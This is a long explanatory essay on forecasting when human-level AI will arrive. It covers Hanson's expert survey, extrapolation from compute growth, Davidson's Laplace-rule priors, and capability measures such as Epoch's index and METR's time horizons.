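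AI Impacts also considers the explanation that newcomers overestimate the significance of recent progress because they haven't lived through an earlier boom that came to little. The survey can't distinguish this from real acceleration, because both would make people with short careers report a large share of the distance covered in a short time. People may also have picked a figure such as 10 or 15% without thinking much about the length of the period. Working backwards from the medians, a typical newcomer with five years in the area would have answered about 15%, and a typical veteran with twenty years about 12%. Those are reconstructions, not reported answers, but if the real percentages hardly varied with career length, the extrapolated dates would necessarily be later for people with longer careers.

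The choice of subfields probably explains some of the remaining difference. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. Nobody named these in 2016, because AI Impacts had surveyed only machine learning researchers, who worked in the part of AI where methods were working best. Their estimates would be too short if human-level AI also needs progress in the slower subfields, and about right if machine learning can solve those subfields' problems too.

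Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, written before the larger survey, worries that Hanson may have inspired modesty or agreement in the people he questioned, since he asked them in conversation and their answers agree with his own view. He had also already published his own estimate of 5 to 10%. But a group that merely echoed him would not have given answers ranging from under 0.5% to past human level, so his influence can hardly be the main explanation.

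Her more interesting suggestion is that Hanson and his respondents may have meant different things by acceleration. Someone who expects a field to grow by a steady percentage each year might well say that it isn't accelerating. Suppose a subfield rose from 1% of human level to 6% in twenty years, covering about 5% of the distance. If it continues in a straight line, it will reach human level in another 376 years. But a sixfold rise in twenty years is also a doubling every 7.7 years, and at that rate the subfield needs only 4.1 more doublings, or 31 years. A respondent could fairly answer "five percent, no acceleration" while expecting either kind of growth, and Hanson didn't ask how far from zero the subfield was at the start, which would have distinguished them. The 2016 question is better on this point. Under steady exponential growth, the second half of any career contains more progress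 than the first, so someone who expected such growth should have answered "the second half", as most people did.

### Checking the answers against what happened

The median date of 2392 is too far off to check, but a straight line also implies how far each subfield should have come by 2026. Cardie's estimate that language covered 20% of the distance to human ability in the twenty years to 2013 works out at one percentage point a year, which would put it a third of the way there in 2026. Kautz's answer would put language at 15% by then. Mitchell's would put analogical reasoning at 8.5%, and Dollar's would put robotic grasping at no more than 1.6%.

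The slow estimate looks badly wrong for language. In 1993 the subfield hoped to build machines that could translate, answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Language models now pass for people in short typed conversations, in Finnish as well as English. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, says in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that translation "seems like a solved problem". Hanson himself now thinks AI is great at writing essays. The researchers surveyed in 2016 came much closer when they forecast these tasks directly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024 and at high-school essays by 2026.

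These are impressions more than measurements, and Garicano adds that there is no less translation work than before, so his "solved" may not cover everything a translator does. A defender of the slow estimate could also say that the hardest part of language remains, such as the deeper question answering that Norvig thought far off in 2014. But the rule of judging a subfield as people conceived it twenty years earlier weakens this defence. If one-third of the distance from the systems of 1993 is enough to converse, translate and write essays at a near-human standard, then the remaining two-thirds must be mostly things the subfield was not trying to do.

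The 2016 respondents were not necessarily good forecasters in general. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gave their milestone forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecaster scores 0.

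Analogical reasoning is harder to judge. In a later comment on Hanson's post, a reader suggested two advances that together covered less than 15% of the distance. One was arithmetic on word meanings, in which a program stores each word as a list of numbers and can start from "king", subtract "man", add "woman" and get a result close to "queen". The other was a kind of image-generating network. Language models have since learned to complete many verbal analogies without anyone writing a program for the purpose, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 3.5 percentage points in the subfield since 2012. But books and school tests are full of analogies, so a model's correct answers may come partly from text it was trained on. Mitchell's estimate also didn't describe what 100% would look like. Later progress is evidence against the slow estimate, though weaker evidence than it is for language.

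The straight-line estimate looks better in hindsight for robotic grasping. In his recent writing, Hanson sees only limited gains from attempts to train AI for physical tasks with physics simulations, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 still thought machines were seventeen years from wiring a new house. But twelve years is too short a time to confirm an estimate of two thousand years. Suppose grasping was at 1% of human level in 2014. It would now be at about 1.6% on Dollar's straight line, and at 3.3% if it doubled every seven years. A robot would still be clumsy at either level, but with the doubling, grasping would reach human level around 2060. Dollar himself had noticed acceleration, so he had reason to think the straight line too slow.

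Hanson's condition about a similar regime helps explain the pattern. Deep learning changed language researchers' tools, and then their funding and numbers, so the two decades before 2013 were a poor guide to the decade after. But the condition is much easier to apply in hindsight. When AI Impacts interviewed him in 2019, Hanson considered whether the boom then under way differed from earlier ones. He took AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, as the obvious candidate for a break with the past, and judged it in line with the uneven progress of the previous seventy years. He still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. A forecaster can therefore accept the condition, look for a change of regime, and still miss one that has already begun.

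### What Hanson says now

Hanson has continued to expect slow progress. When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, an online magazine asked several writers on AI for the year by which human-level AI was as likely as not. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson answered roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" human-level AI would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. His 2150 estimate is more than two centuries earlier than the median of his own survey, but within the range he drew from it in 2012.

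His reasons came more from his own history than from the survey. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be close to human thinking, and left for Silicon Valley. He now says that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950 and that people are bad at judging distances in AI. The warning is fair, but it also applies to his survey, since an expert who says 5% is judging a distance too. He looks instead at how much is paid for each kind of work. Far more money goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. He will start worrying about AI displacing people when AI's share of these payments is high, and he describes that share as very low and rising very slowly.

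In his more recent *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Hanson gives no date. He asks whether an AI that becomes superb at a few subjects can then easily learn the rest, or whether developers must work hard on each. He thinks the second is more likely. He grants that AI has made fast gains in mathematics and coding, which he attributes to how easily a computer can check the answers, but he is sceptical of the reported acceleration. He thinks that even if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly in those two subjects, they would take decades to spread through the world economy. As evidence, he notes that total pay in software has not noticeably risen, although he thinks economics predicts that it would if AI were making programmers much more productive.

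One reader replied that it is too early to look for this in wages. Software engineers had realised what AI agents could do only about a year earlier, the reader said, and the more alert executives had begun to adapt about six months earlier, so none of them had yet been through a full round of annual reviews and hiring plans. Another reader argued that people must still review and approve what the systems produce, which would limit the economic effect of even superhuman programmers.

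These objections matter because Hanson has changed his end point. In 2012 he asked how close machines were to human ability at the tasks of a subfield, so a machine that translated as well as a person would have counted as 100% even if nobody bought it. Payments and wages instead measure how far employers have adopted AI, which can lag well behind what AI can do. He may be right that adoption takes decades, but slow adoption would not support the estimates of 80 or 180 years for language that he drew from his survey.

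## Counting growing inputs instead of years

Developers put far more computation, money and research into AI in 2025 than in 1995, but a straight-line estimate wrongly treats every year as the same amount of work. A forecaster can allow for the difference by counting inputs instead of years. They can measure the distance to human-like behaviour in multiples of an input such as compute, or treat all the effort so far as a run of failed attempts and estimate how likely the next stretch of effort is to succeed. Either method can shorten an estimate from centuries to years, but only under some assumptions about whether the field advances by adding a fixed amount of input or by multiplying the input by a fixed factor.

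### The record of training compute

Compute is the input with the best long-term data. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone systems, the earliest from 1952, and fitted exponential trends to the estimates.

| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | Error band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17–29 months |
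| 2010–2022, ordinary models | 72 | 6 months | 4–9 months |
| Late 2015–2022, largest models | 16 | 10 months | 8–17 months |

Until about 2010, compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years, which suggests that researchers relied mostly on better chips. Compute then grew much faster than chips improved. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

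The estimated doubling time depends a good deal on which systems are included. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used 15 systems and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov found that growth almost stalled between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3 took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses mixed two trends, since companies began training a separate class of very large models in late 2015. But they chose which models belonged to that class by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and say they aren't confident in the distinction.

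Growth has not slowed since. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold in all. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, which multiply to roughly the fivefold growth in compute. Most of that growth therefore still comes from higher spending.

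A year is therefore a poor unit for comparing periods. Training compute would take twenty years to grow about 2,500-fold at the rate before 2010, but takes less than five at the current rate.

### One per cent as seven doublings

Kurzweil recalls that halfway through the fifteen-year genome project, researchers had finished only 1% of the genome, and sceptics felt vindicated. They would have been right if the pace had stayed constant, because the other 99% would have taken more than 740 years. Kurzweil answers that 1% is only about seven yearly doublings from 100%. The total had already grown a hundredfold and had to do so once more, so 1% was halfway on a logarithmic scale.

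Mark Xu, in an essay based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, illustrates this with someone who has $1 growing at 10% a year and wants $10 billion. Reaching that goal takes about 241 years. The first $1 billion takes 217 years, and the last $9 billion takes only 24 more. If the saver waited until they had a tenth of the money and multiplied the elapsed time by ten, they would estimate 2,174 years in total, about nine times the actual figure. On a logarithmic scale, the saver is a tenth of the way there at $10, after 24 years, and multiplying that time by ten gives roughly the right answer.

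In both examples, the quantity that grows is the one people want, letters of the genome for the sequencers and dollars for the saver. Compute is only an input, so the extrapolation also depends on how the expert's "1% of the way" changes when compute doubles.

Suppose a field has come 1% of the way in fifty years while its inputs doubled every two years, for a total of 25 doublings. If progress is proportional to inputs, the field needs 6.6 more doublings and will finish in about thirteen years. If each doubling instead adds the same amount of progress, the other 99% will take 2,475 doublings, or 4,950 years, which is the same estimate a straight-line extrapolation gives. Exponential growth in inputs therefore shortens the estimate only if later doublings add more progress than earlier ones.

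Kurzweil tends to pass over this step. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes his example of Garry Kasparov, who scorned the state of computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Kurzweil credits the relentless doubling of computer power every year. Five yearly doublings make a 32-fold increase, but, as with perplexity, nobody could have predicted the standard of chess from that figure alone. A critical article in HuffPost complains similarly that reducing the cost of DNA sequencing, while hard, is far easier than designing software that simulates human cognition. This is fair, though a harder problem could start at a smaller fraction.

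### What 372 more years would require

Xu and Shulman use the growth of compute to argue against the long estimates from Hanson's survey. The compute available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold during the twenty years in which the experts reported 5% progress. Anyone who extends that pace for another 372 years, the median from Hanson's sample, is therefore assuming that compute will keep growing as it did in those twenty years.

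They work out how much compute this would mean by the 2390s. If the world economy grows at its historical 3.5% a year for 372 years, the money available for the largest training run rises by a factor of about 10⁵. The price of compute has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. If that continues for 372 years, or 48 such periods, each dollar will buy 10⁴⁸ times as much. Together, these increases give 10⁵³ times as much compute. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the largest run would use 10⁷⁶ FLOP. The calculation is deliberately cautious, because it leaves out any increase in the share of the economy that goes to AI.

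Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, cites an estimate by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Erdil's ceiling from thermodynamics, which doesn't depend on guesses about animals, was 10⁴⁵. A training run of 10⁷⁶ FLOP would be 10³⁵ times Cotra's figure. It would also take more energy than has ever reached the Earth, at least with ordinary irreversible computing, in which erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. Since evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, it is very hard to believe that engineers would need 10³⁵ times as much computation to match it.

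Physical limits alone don't imply an earlier date for human-level AI. If each 5% of the distance needed another thousandfold increase in compute, and compute can't grow by 10⁵³, human-level AI would never arrive, or at least not by this route. The comparison with evolution points to an earlier date because it suggests that far less compute is enough. In that case, the experts' percentages would have to rise by more than 5% per thousandfold increase towards the end.

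Xu and Shulman support this with the example of chimpanzees. A human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan had passed. Yet people would probably rate a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities as far less than 90% of the way to human performance. Much of what we count as human ability seems to come from the last small increase, so someone estimating evolution's fractional progress would have given very low figures until almost the end. One species is weak evidence about how machines will develop, but it shows that estimates of progress can be low even when human performance is close.

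Today's faster growth in compute makes the estimated date earlier, but the total growth required is no more plausible. Suppose the experts' twenty years contained the 2,500-fold growth implied by Sevilla and colleagues' trend, and that each further 2,500-fold increase brings the same progress. At the current fivefold a year, the estimate falls from 372 years to about 90. Compute would still have to grow 10⁶³-fold over that period.

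The reductio is much weaker against the shorter survey estimates. For the 142 years implied by the 2016 respondents with long careers, the same calculation gives 10⁴³ FLOP, only a hundred times Cotra's figure. Her figure covers the computation inside animals' nervous systems but leaves out the world they lived in, which anyone repeating evolution on a computer would have to simulate. This omission hardly matters when the estimate exceeds hers by 35 orders of magnitude, but it might when the gap is only two. Xu and Shulman concede that this case is more arguable, though they still think the number is far too high, because engineers can design things deliberately and evolution couldn't.

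For the 36-year estimate from the whole 2016 sample, the sum gives a little over 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about thirty times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This amount is not absurd, but Xu and Shulman object that developers had been multiplying the compute in their largest models by ten every year and cannot do so for another thirty years.

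### Is compute what holds the field back?

One reply to the reductio is that compute may not be the bottleneck. A researcher in 1960 with an unlimited computer would still not have known what program to run on it. If the field mainly lacks ideas, the extra compute will go unused, and the estimate of 372 years could still be right.

This reply is reasonable for modest amounts of compute but gets weaker as the amounts grow. With enough compute, search can replace ideas, which is roughly how evolution worked. At 10⁷⁶ FLOP, a defender of the long estimate has to explain why a crude imitation of evolution would fail even with 10³⁵ times evolution's resources. One possible explanation is that evolution was lucky. Intelligent life might emerge on very few planets, and we would find ourselves on one of them however rare they were, so evolution on Earth could have used less compute than is needed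 to produce intelligence reliably. Xu and Shulman doubt that this effect hides much extra difficulty, partly because evolution has produced similar abilities several times in separate lineages.

Hanson himself seems to accept that progress follows inputs. He has suggested that better algorithms come mostly from better hardware, because there are always plenty of decent ideas but most are too expensive to explore until computers improve. He has also counted the remaining distance in doublings of the economy, in his work on "ems", software copies of particular human brains that he thinks might arrive before ordinary AI reaches human level. If ordinary AI needs three more centuries and the world economy doubles every fifteen years, he reasons, ordinary AI is twenty doublings away. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and these take ten months if an economy run by ems doubles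 every month.

Hanson apparently uses the centuries to measure how much more input the field needs, with the date depending on how fast the world can supply it. This view is consistent, but it won't reassure a reader who finds 10⁵³ absurd. Twenty doublings would make the economy about a million times larger, and over the same three centuries the falling price of compute would add another 39 orders of magnitude. Hanson could reply that hardware will stop improving long before then and that progress follows the size of the economy instead. He would then need to explain why an economy a million times larger, with computers not much better than ours, would be about the right size. Xu and Shulman sent him a draft of their essay, but he didn't respond.

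### Estimating chances from a run of failures

All of this still relies on somebody's judgement of how far AI has come, which Davidson tries to do without. He imagines a person isolated since 1956 who is told each year only what resources went into AI research and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by some later year.

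He starts from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) gives the derivation. After *n* successes in a row, the chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2), which shrinks but never reaches zero. One way to remember the rule is to imagine one success and one failure before the real trials began.

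It's easy to generalise by pretending that there was one success and *b* failures. Statisticians call this starting belief a Beta(1, *b*) distribution, and a larger *b* means that success looked harder from the outset. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1), the chance that the one after it fails too is (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2), and so on. Multiply *m* of these fractions together and nearly everything cancels, leaving (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*) as the chance of *m* more failures. Therefore:

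chance of success within the next *m* trials = *m* / (*b* + *n* + *m*)

With Laplace's *b* = 1, Davidson counts 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020 and 16 more years to 2036, which gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by 2036. Starting from 2026, there are 70 failed years, and the chance of AGI in the next ten is 10/81, or 12%. Astral Codex Ten used almost the same rule to guess how long a trend will last, and here the trend is 70 years without AGI.

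Awkwardly, the answer Laplace's rule gives depends on the length of a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. The first treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The second treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or 52%. They have the same evidence but started from different beliefs. Before any observations, the first gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance, while the second gave it only 1/11.

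Sevilla and Erdil recommend using the value the rule approaches as trials become very short. If nothing has happened in *T* years, the chance that nothing happens in the next *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For AI, with *T* = 70 and *t* = 10, the chance of success within the next ten years is 12.5%. After seventy years without success, using trials of a year or a month hardly changes the result.

### From 12% to 97%

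The estimate depends heavily on whether a trial is a year or a unit of effort. Suppose the total effort ever put into AI doubles every two years. Over the next decade it will double five times, to 32 times its current level, so that decade will contain 31 times as much effort as all the years before it. If we divide past effort into 70 equal units, the next decade contains 2,170 of them. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of success in that decade of 2,170/2,241, or 97%.

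The starting belief can lower this number, but only if it is very pessimistic. The table shows the forecast for different values of 1/(1 + *b*), the chance of success on the first trial.

| Chance on the first trial | Next 10 years, counted as years | Next 10 years, counted in equal units of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 93% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 67% |
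| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

The two columns aren't comparable row by row, because the first trial means something different in each. If effort has doubled every two years since 1956, the field did not complete the first of its 70 units until about 2013. A forecaster who gives that unit a 1 in 300 chance of success is therefore giving the first 57 years of AI research a combined chance of 1 in 300.

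There is good reason to distrust the 97%. If total effort doubles every two years, each two-year period contains as much effort as all of history before it, and by this rule that much effort has about an even chance of success. A forecaster using the rule from the beginning would have given roughly even odds on AGI arriving within two years, thirty-five times in a row. If those odds were right, the chance of AGI failing to arrive all 35 times would be about 3 in 100 billion. Something is wrong with the assumption that a unit of effort today is worth as much as one in 1960.

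A reader's comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, reaches the same aggressive conclusion by a different argument. If the number of people who wonder about AI dates grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live during the last doubling, so one picked at random should expect to live close to AGI's arrival. But people could have made this argument with equal justification in 1975 or 1995.

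The alternative is to make each trial a fixed percentage increase in total effort. Early effort then counts for much more per unit, because it is easier to increase a small total by 1% than a large one. If total effort doubles every two years, there have been 35 doublings since 1956 and there will be five more in the next decade. Treating each doubling as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 5/41, or 12%, chance of success in that decade. This is about the same as when we counted years, because inputs that grow at a constant exponential rate go through the same number of percentage increases every year.

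Davidson prefers percentage increases, based on an economic model in which technology improves at the rate δ*LA*^φ. Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If φ is below 1, *A* eventually becomes proportional to total research effort raised to a fixed power, so every 1% increase in total effort raises *A* by about the same percentage as the last. Davidson then assumes that each percentage increase in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. If φ had been 1 or more, the growth in researchers should have raised that rate.

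### Davidson's estimates

Counting percentage increases in inputs raises the probability of success only when those inputs grow faster than usual. Davidson first sets a chance of success for an ordinary calendar year of research, then asks how unusual the growth in AI's inputs has been.

He thinks Laplace's own starting point is indefensible. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. To find something better, he looks at several groups of comparable achievements:

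- He lists eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields did reach, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the fact that he picked successes, he gets a first-year chance of about 1 in 300.
- Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that would transform society. If each had more than a 1 in 100 chance every year, we should expect such a transformation far more often than seems realistic.
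- Perhaps two technological developments in history have changed work and society as much as AGI would, which suggests a chance below 1 in 130.
- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a probability of about 1 in 170 per year.

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central figure of 1 in 300. With that central figure, *b* is 299, and the formula gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, for AGI by 2036.

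He takes 4.3% a year as typical growth in research effort, based on the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year. At that rate, each year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year of typical growth. The 64 years of failure therefore count as roughly 159 years and the sixteen years to 2036 as roughly 40, which gives 40/498, or 8%.

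Compute has grown even faster, but Davidson has to decide how a doubling of compute compares with a doubling of research. He bases one comparison on image recognition, where better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings, while total research effort doubled about once. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. He also tries anchoring the estimate to biology. In one version, the trials begin at 10²¹ FLOP, about what a human brain performs in two weeks, and AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time the largest training run reaches Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Averaging several such methods gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

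| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are all probabilities of AGI by 2036. The last column assumes that serious attempts began only when computers comparable to the brain became affordable, around 2000, so earlier failures are weak evidence. Davidson also tried starting dates as early as 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since then equally would cut his 4% to about 0.2%, but this gives an ancient year the same chance of producing AGI as a modern one. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate falls only to about 3%.

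His overall estimate gives equal weight to the three kinds of trial and assigns a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. The resulting chance of AGI is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the report, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2044.

### How much to trust the result

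A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argues that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability, and calls the method useless. The phrase is certainly artificial, but the number can be restated without it. In Davidson's central case, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 is the same as an even chance of success within 299 years. People can have opinions about that, even if they can't justify them very well. A stronger objection would be that the forecast depends mostly on this opinion. Moving the first-year chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 multiplies the calendar-year forecast by six.

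Another objection, raised in the discussion of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is that the trials aren't independent, because improving technology makes later attempts more likely to work. Davidson tested this with models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so success is very unlikely in the early years and more likely later. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same as before. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%, depending on the number of achievements. The change is small because someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived can't tell whether most of the achievements remain or just one.

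Some of Davidson's assumptions about inputs are already out of date. His more cautious scenario assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, with compute at a hundredth of its 2020 price. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used most of that in 2025, eleven years early. If we rerun the version anchored to evolution from Grok 4's level, another ten years of compute growth at the current rate would give a 21% chance of AGI, compared with the 13% he got for sixteen years in the cautious scenario. However, compute may well not keep growing at this rate.

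*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, finds that Davidson's approach generally gives later dates than detailed models of AI development, and describes it as useful mainly as a check on them. Models that share assumptions about how AI works can all be wrong in the same way, and a method that doesn't rely on assumptions about how AI works won't share those errors.

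The method also takes no account of progress short of AGI itself. Davidson acknowledges this and thought in 2021 that it made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 it arguably makes them too low. In his central calendar-year case, the chance of AGI in the next year was 1 in 364 after the failures up to 2020. Six years later it has fallen to 1 in 370, even though language models have since learned to hold conversations, write software and pass for people in Turing's test.

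## Choosing a measure of ability

Davidson's method counts only full success, so a forecaster who wants to use the progress of the past few years needs a direct measure of what AI systems can do. The available measures differ in both the shape and the speed of the growth they show. On one widely used index, the best systems have gained a roughly constant 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, while on another measure they have improved several-fold every year.

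### What more compute buys

The compute behind frontier models has grown fivefold a year, but it doesn't follow that their ability has. The best-studied link between the two is a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict a model's loss from its training compute. Loss is a penalty for guessing the next piece of text badly, and it is the logarithm of perplexity. In its simplest form the law is:

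loss = *a* × *C*^(−*k*)

Here *C* is compute, *a* is a constant, and *k* determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a value for *k* of about 0.05. At that value, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰). Even if compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 8.6 years. Researchers have since revised the exponents and added a floor below which loss can't fall, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The million-fold estimate is therefore out of date, but it shows how little an output can change even when an input grows enormously.

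The choice of scale matters even here. If loss falls from 3 to 1.5 between two models, it halves, but perplexity falls by more than a factor of four, from about 20 to 4.5.

Neither scale shows what a model can do for anyone. thezvi, in *AI #196*, a November 2026 issue of a weekly AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI has published the record of its models' perplexity and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. It could work well for that purpose, since it lets observers compare successive models consistently. But a forecaster would still have to match a perplexity to a human ability, which is the same problem as in the chess example.

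### Why a percentage can't keep doubling

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to what the forecaster wants, and people's scores can serve as the target. But most benchmarks report a percentage, which can't grow exponentially for long. A model that scores 60% can't double its score. An exponential curve fitted to a model family's early scores would soon pass 100%, and a straight line would pass it a little later.

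A practical problem is that models learn to ace a benchmark soon after it appears, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 blog post from Second Thoughts. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, but its scores aren't comparable with the old one's, so neither benchmark can show a long trend. A high score also doesn't necessarily make a model useful. By 2018, language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

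Statisticians avoid the 100% ceiling by converting percentages into odds. A 50% chance of success is odds of 1 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1. Odds have no upper limit, and their logarithm has no limit in either direction. The logistic function converts the logarithm of the odds back into a percentage, and its graph is the same S-curve that describes lily pads filling a lake.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

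Epoch AI uses this conversion in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope determines how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty:

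expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If some models have scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, those scores put the two benchmarks on the same scale, so even models with no benchmark in common can be compared.

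The table shows one imaginary benchmark, with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, as the best model's ability rises by 14 points a year.

| Year | Ability | Expected score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 6% | 0.06 to 1 |
| 1 | 126 | 20% | 0.25 to 1 |
| 2 | 140 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 154 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 4 | 168 | 94% | 16 to 1 |

Ability rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially by a factor of about four a year, and the percentage follows an S-curve. The percentage levels off in the last two years because few questions remain that the model gets wrong, so someone who saw only those percentages might wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

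A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports Epoch's estimate that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two rates are close enough to suggest that the steady rise doesn't depend on one organisation's choice of benchmarks.

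The ECI has no obvious end point. Its zero and the size of its points are arbitrary, so a score of 200 means something only in relation to other scores. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that Epoch can combine so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to anything outside them, but that this makes the index harder to interpret.

### The time horizon

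METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures ability by human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is a plausible stand-in for difficulty because, as METR (2025) explained in a post with the same title, AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step but fail to string many steps together.

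No single benchmark had tasks easy enough for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets. One has 66 very short tasks that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds, while another has research problems on which experts might spend eight hours. The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, most of them to do with software. Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR gets from these to a time horizon:

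- Several software engineers, typically about four, attempt each task against the clock. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
- For 29% of the tasks it has no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, and it uses an expert's estimate.
- Each AI system attempts the tasks, usually several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
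- METR then fits a logistic curve relating the system's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

α is higher for more able systems, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and *t* = 2^(α/β). Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. Its chance of success on a four-hour task, two doublings longer, is 23%. It has an 80% chance only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less, so the choice of success rate changes its time horizon by a factor of five.

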